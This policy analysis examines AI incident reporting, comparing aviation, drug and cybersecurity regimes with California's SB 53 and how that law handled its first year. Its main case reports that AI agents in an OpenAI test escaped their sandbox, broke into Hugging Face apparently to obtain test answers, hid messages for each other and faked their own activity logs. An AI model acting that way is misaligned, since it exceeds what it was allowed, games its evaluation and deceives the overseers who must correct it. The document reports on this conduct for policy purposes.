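**Aviation.** NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People in aviation confidentially report mistakes and near misses to NASA, and in return get some immunity from FAA penalties, such as the suspension of a pilot's certificate. The group added a mention of this immunity after the draft, but a footnote credits it to a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. The group concluded that reporting works better with safe harbors or other incentives, but did not say what an AI developer should get.

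Confidential reporting seems to help people learn from incidents. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* found this effect in 2,208 voluntary reports from commercial pilots in Europe. But how often pilots reported depended on the kind of mistake they had made, and incidents caused by poor decisions yielded especially few lessons. AI companies might likewise report a strange malfunction more readily than their own decision to release a model too early.

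Incentives also differ between aviation and AI. A pilot who reports a near miss was in danger too, whereas an AI company's customers usually suffer the harm, and a broad liability shield could prevent an injured family from suing. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer said that reporting could lead to litigation, which would make such a policy hard to pass. Jeanmarie, of the nonprofit The Future Society, argued that a well-designed system reduces that risk, because a company that takes part can show a court that it acted responsibly. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, unless they were willfully negligent. The family could still sue under that kind of protection.

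Aviation also has independent accident investigators, which the group did not propose for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union should follow aviation by separating reporting from liability and setting up independent bodies to investigate.

Drug manufacturers must report adverse reactions to the FDA, and doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. The reports go into a public database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). MedWatch takes reports about drugs and medical devices, and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collects reports about vaccines. None of these systems needs a list of possible side effects in advance, and the group wanted this feature most for AI.

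The group warned that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, and gave vaccine reactions as an example. It cited *Adverse drug event reporting systems* (Bailey, Peddie and colleagues, 2016), which mainly compares 108 systems for reporting drug reactions. The study found 1,782 different data fields across those systems, which makes it hard to combine their results. This is weak support for the claim about vaccines, but it is a good argument for a standard AI reporting form.

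*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, provides better evidence. The studies estimated what share of the reactions found through intensive monitoring had never reached the ordinary reporting system. The median was 94%. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. These figures don't measure compliance with a legal duty, because doctors generally choose whether to report, but they are a fair warning about the voluntary half of a hybrid system. A state that received 6% of cases might still notice a new problem with a popular chatbot, but it would have little idea how common the problem was.

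The report says little about vehicles beyond noting that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of defects, but vehicle regulation is the clearest example of its advice to use existing powers. Manufacturers must tell the agency about defects, injuries and deaths linked to their products, and the agency can use its recall powers when a pattern appears.

**Cybersecurity.** The group wrote that hybrid systems had already worked, and gave CISA's as its example. Federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA by then, but the rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to do so was only a proposal. It would give them 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still unfinished on 4 September 2026, when Fein, Skeath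 and Leslie wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that it might finally be taking shape.

CISA's experience supports the advice to start narrow, though it does not yet show that a hybrid system works. Companies objected that the proposed definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, and CISA took more time over the rule in response to this and other complaints, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

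### Where the comparisons break down

Reports are useful only if people can tell that something reportable has happened, which Gailmard and colleagues list among the limits of their proposal. A near miss in the air is hard for the crew to overlook, but an AI error can look exactly like a correct answer. The father in the example has no reason to doubt the dose until the child falls ill, and even then he may blame the illness.

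Automated monitoring only partly solves the problem. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were problems with running a service, which software can probably detect more easily than bad medical advice. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, which are mainly what aviation's confidential reports cover. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering companies liability protection, or credit from regulators for good faith, to encourage them to disclose near misses.

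It is also harder to say what caused an AI harm, or even to count the harms. Medicine has some of the same trouble. According to the National Academies, the FDA treats a report as evidence that a reaction is associated with a drug, not that the drug caused it. But a drug has a fixed formula, while a chatbot's answer depends on the version of the model, the operator's instructions and the wording of the question, and the same question may produce different answers. If the chatbot tells a thousand parents the wrong dose, Sidhu and colleagues' survey offers no settled rule for whether that is one incident or a thousand.

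The number of reports is hard to interpret without figures on how often people use the model. Fifty reports of wrong doses would be alarming if they came from a thousand conversations, but much less so if they came from a hundred million. Companies hold these figures, so the state would need to ask for them along with the reports.

The AI Incidents Monitor, a public database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has the same weakness. It uses machine learning to find AI incidents in news stories. The California group praised its reach but noted that it depends mostly on the press, so a child who recovers after two days in hospital would probably never appear in it. The OECD notes that incidents involving generative AI have increased rapidly since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. More harm, more use and more press coverage could each explain the increase.

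The most serious mismatch is that an AI developer may not see the harm its model causes. An airline knows where its planes are, but an AI developer may know very little about what other companies do with its model. It may see nothing at all if it has released the model openly, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged elsewhere in the report that developers of open models may be unable to track the models' effects, so they suggested that companies which host models for others could publish figures on downloads and use.

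The report did not apply this point to incident reporting, where its example puts the duty on developers. It did allow for mandatory reporting wherever in the supply chain information matters most, which could include the chatbot company. Mandatory reporting should include that company, at least for serious injuries, because it has access to the conversation and a way to receive complaints, and the evidence from medicine gives little reason to expect it to report voluntarily.

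### Can a narrow definition catch surprises?

The group hoped to discover harms that nobody had thought to list, yet it advised starting with "a tightly defined set of harms". These aims are compatible if the definition sets a strict threshold for how bad an outcome must be without restricting its cause. For example, a rule that covered any hospital stay to which an AI system contributed would include stays caused by a wrong dose and by failures nobody has imagined yet. A rule that listed causes, such as help with making a weapon, would cover only what its drafters had foreseen. The group leaned toward defining harms by outcome, and gave material harm to life, property or financial interests as examples.

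New kinds of harm are harder to capture with reporting criteria. If months of conversation with a chatbot gradually made some people unable to cope without it, there might never be a single event serious enough to report. The group proposed that agencies regularly review the reports and update the criteria, as California has done by amending its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of information. But an agency that looks only at the reports it asked for will miss harms outside its criteria.

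Voluntary reports could fill that gap if they cover harms that the mandatory rules exclude. Gailmard and colleagues recommend a tiered system, with mandatory reports for a few severe events and voluntary ones for lesser harms. They concede that starting narrowly could direct scarce resources toward more speculative harms, but say this focus doesn't make existing problems such as bias less important.

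A tiered system needs staff to read the voluntary reports, even though most will be minor and many will be wrong. It also needs someone with the power to act on them. The group suggested that legislators could let agencies widen the reporting criteria, because otherwise the law would have to be amended to cover each new kind of harm.

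## What did the law do with incident reporting, and how did its first year go?

SB 53 adopted the Working Group's idea of incident reporting but defined reportable events very narrowly. The main test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. California officials said the law did not require a report, and the governor has since proposed a broader rule.

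### What developers must report

SB 53's official text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
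- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Because of the September 2025 amendments, only deception is reportable before any harm occurs. A company whose most powerful model is stolen therefore does not have to tell the state unless the theft leads to an injury or a catastrophe.

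A frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

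Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those that members of the public submit. California's public records law does not apply to incident reports. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

If a large developer fails to report an incident, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for being classed as "large". Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for them.

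The Labor Code sections that protect whistleblowers define a critical safety incident more widely than the reporting rules do. Their definition covers all foundation models, not just frontier models, and includes the theft of weights even if it causes only property damage. An employee who guards a smaller model's weights could therefore qualify for whistleblower protection, even though the company would not have to report their theft.

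### How the rules compare with the group's advice

The Working Group advised starting with a narrow set of harms, and SB 53 does. But it restricts the causes of harm as well as the severity, so it is poor at catching unexpected incidents. If a chatbot's wrong advice on a dose put a child in hospital, the developer would probably have no duty to report it. The child would have suffered a bodily injury, but nobody would have stolen the model, and a wrong answer is probably not a "loss of control", a term the law does not define.

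SB 53 also gives Cal OES no power to add new kinds of incident, although the group had suggested letting an agency widen the criteria. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but only on the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Changing the definition of an incident requires a new law.

SB 53 only partly follows the California Report's advice to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. The public can use the state's reporting channel, but only for critical safety incidents, and the form must ask why the event qualifies as one, which few users could answer. Voluntary reports were supposed to catch harms that the mandatory rules miss, but the same narrow definition applies to both.

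The law follows the group's advice more closely on sharing. Cal OES and the Attorney General may, but need not, pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The list of recipients leaves out other AI developers, whose models might have the same flaw. Companies that report get confidentiality but no protection from penalties or lawsuits, although the need for such protection was the main lesson the group took from aviation.

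Cal OES may let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer that chooses this option but breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53. The option could reduce duplicate paperwork, as the group wanted. But the federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state might have to rely on a federal agency to tell it about incidents.

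### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off some of their safeguards for the test. The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

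The California Assembly's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. No injuries were reported, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither is reported to have explained which parts of the definition the incident did not meet, so the state's exact grounds are unclear. The table applies the four categories to what is publicly known.

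| Kind of incident | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights | No reported injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but with limited damage | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but no reported injury | No |
| Deception of the developer | The agents hid some of their activity | Unclear |

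Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by LawAI, also concluded that only deception might apply. Writing in July, they were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An investigation published in late August by two AI research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue, but they came out after Cal OES had given its view at the hearing.

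It also matters that the agents were taking part in a test. The public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's text supports them, because it excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability.

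The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought an incident with no injuries and little financial damage fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the law is aimed at. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that carry out unsupervised cyberattacks or evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. The requirement also concerns the future risk the deception reveals, not the damage done. There is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the incident once it knew about the faked logs, although a court could easily disagree.

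The California Assembly's background paper for legislators described the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the one category that might have applied. John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the hearing, declined to classify the incident until the company had finished investigating, according to the CalMatters transcript (2026).

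### Would a report have helped?

The state would probably have learned very little from a report to Cal OES. Arnold and Llerena list questions that officials would need answered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how quickly OpenAI noticed, and whether there had been earlier warnings. SB 53 does not require a developer to answer any of them.

METR and Redwood Research gave the public much more detail, but they depended on OpenAI for access. The company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. An investigator with legal powers would not have to accept such limits.

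SB 53 gives the state another way to learn about unreleased models. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill previously required companies to publish these assessments, but the September amendments made them confidential. Cal OES must also limit access to staff who need to know. Arnold and Llerena criticized such restrictions because federal agencies may be better placed than a state to act on a national security risk.

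Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that OpenAI's public disclosure had led Anthropic to check about 141,000 logs from its own tests. A confidential report could not have prompted that check. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organizations' systems because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. At least one of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with non-frontier models.

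Those numbers also weaken the argument that a broader definition would overwhelm Cal OES with reports. There were only three cases in 141,000 logs, and the governor's office later put the number of recent incidents of this type across the industry in the dozens, few enough for a small team to read. The Working Group's worry about too many reports applies much better to harms from everyday chatbot use, where there could be thousands of minor cases.

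Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden, they would let a company send a brief notice during an emergency and the details afterwards. An agency could adjust the rules and demand more information. This seems a better design than SB 53's, which requires companies to establish how dangerous an event was before they know whether to report it.

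### What the politicians and OpenAI wanted

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that there was more work to do. By September he was defending his earlier bill, SB 1047, telling Mission Local that it would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. This is plausible, but it does not show that the bill would have stopped the break-in.

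Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of the rules on which companies the law covers, but not of its definition of an incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in the information the state could get about a serious cyberattack.

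OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Lindsay had already told the hearing that the company supported requiring frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) that Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. He did not need an incident report to do this. His investigation fits the Working Group's advice to use existing powers, but he could act only because the incident was already public.

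### How much has the state learned?

There appears to be no public count of the reports Cal OES has received. If the first yearly summary lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, companies failed to report incidents, or the law's definition excluded the incidents that occurred.

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The known disputes concern requirements other than incident reporting. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026). In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders could make these accusations because the law requires companies to publish safety documents,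 but they have no similar way to notice a missing incident report.

### California's response

On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts and recommend changes to AI safety law by 16 November. The recommendations were to include a new definition of critical safety incidents that covered a range of loss-of-control events, including those that companies had recently reported. The order did not change what companies had to report, but it suggests that the governor's office also thought the existing definition was too narrow.

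In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on placing independent auditors inside large developers' labs and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. This revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main proposals:

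- expand safety incident reporting;
- set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

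The announcement's proposals don't cover whistleblowers, so contractors would still lack protection unless legislators added it. The proposals also need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on this after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

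Some of the people behind the 2025 California report had reached a similar view about incidents. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 by Ziosi and twelve co-authors. The co-authors included Cuéllar, Singer and Ian Klaus from the 2025 report, and Michael Chen, who now works at Cal OES. *Trust but Verify* called SB 53 a critical first step but said California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also said that early decisions, including how to sort incoming information about incidents, would shape the system for years.

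### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would not have clearly required a report on the Hugging Face break-in either. Arnold and Llerena found that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. If California amends its definition and the other two states do not, companies could face reporting rules that differ between states.

The states differ more on whistleblower protection. New York's general whistleblower law has no 50-person threshold, so a worker who reports a smaller danger may be better protected at a New York AI company than at a California one.

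A federal law could override these state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. In September 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive AI law, as Mission Local noted, and Newsom said in an executive order that month that federal action was not forthcoming. In November, he called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states could exceed. A federal law that instead set a maximum could block the broader reporting rules California is now considering.
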